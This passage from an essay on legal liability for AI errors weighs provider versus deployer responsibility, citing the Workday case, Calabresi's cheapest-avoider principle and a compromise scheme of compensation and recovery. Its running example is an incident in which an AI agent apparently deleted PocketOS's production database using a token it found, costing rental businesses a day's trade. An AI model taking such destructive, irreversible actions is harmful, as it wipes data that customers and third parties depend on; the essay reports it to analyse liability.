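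Bessent and Trahan would put more of the burden on providers, who can fix a weakness once for every customer and often have more money to pay claims. Vendors of AI applications may also be directly liable under existing law. An American court has let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as a legal agent of the employers that used its software.

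The argument for holding the provider liable is weaker when the error depends on facts the provider can't see. Anthropic could train Claude to be more careful with deletions, but it could not know that PocketOS's domain token also controlled the production database. If Anthropic had to pay for every such loss, it might raise prices or block useful actions for customers who had good controls.

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different principle, that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose Railway has 100,000 customers and can add the deletion delay for $200,000, or $2 per customer. If each customer instead spends $300 on extra backups and a token review, the total is $30 million. These figures are invented, but Railway changed the process within about a week, which suggests that the change wasn't very difficult.

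Under the same principle, different parties are responsible in other cases. Only the online shop knows its returns policy, so it can check a refund more easily than the model provider can. In the Munich case, Google could compare an overview with its sources once, whereas every reader would have had to repeat the comparison. That is a good reason to reject the defence that users can check for themselves.

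But companies need to know in advance who must do the checking. If a court decides only after an accident, each company may assume that another is better placed to do it, much as three lawyers can sign a brief that none of them has checked. Working out who could have prevented the loss most cheaply would also be slow and expensive for a rental business that had lost one weekend's trade.

A sensible compromise would be for the deployer to compensate outsiders first, then recover the cost from whichever supplier controlled the part that failed. PocketOS would pay the rental businesses for their losses that Saturday, then claim against Railway for the lack of a delay, minus a share for its own mistake of leaving the token in a file. If Railway's liability were capped at one year's fees, PocketOS would still bear almost the whole cost. The law would therefore have to limit such caps for failures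 that only the supplier could have prevented.
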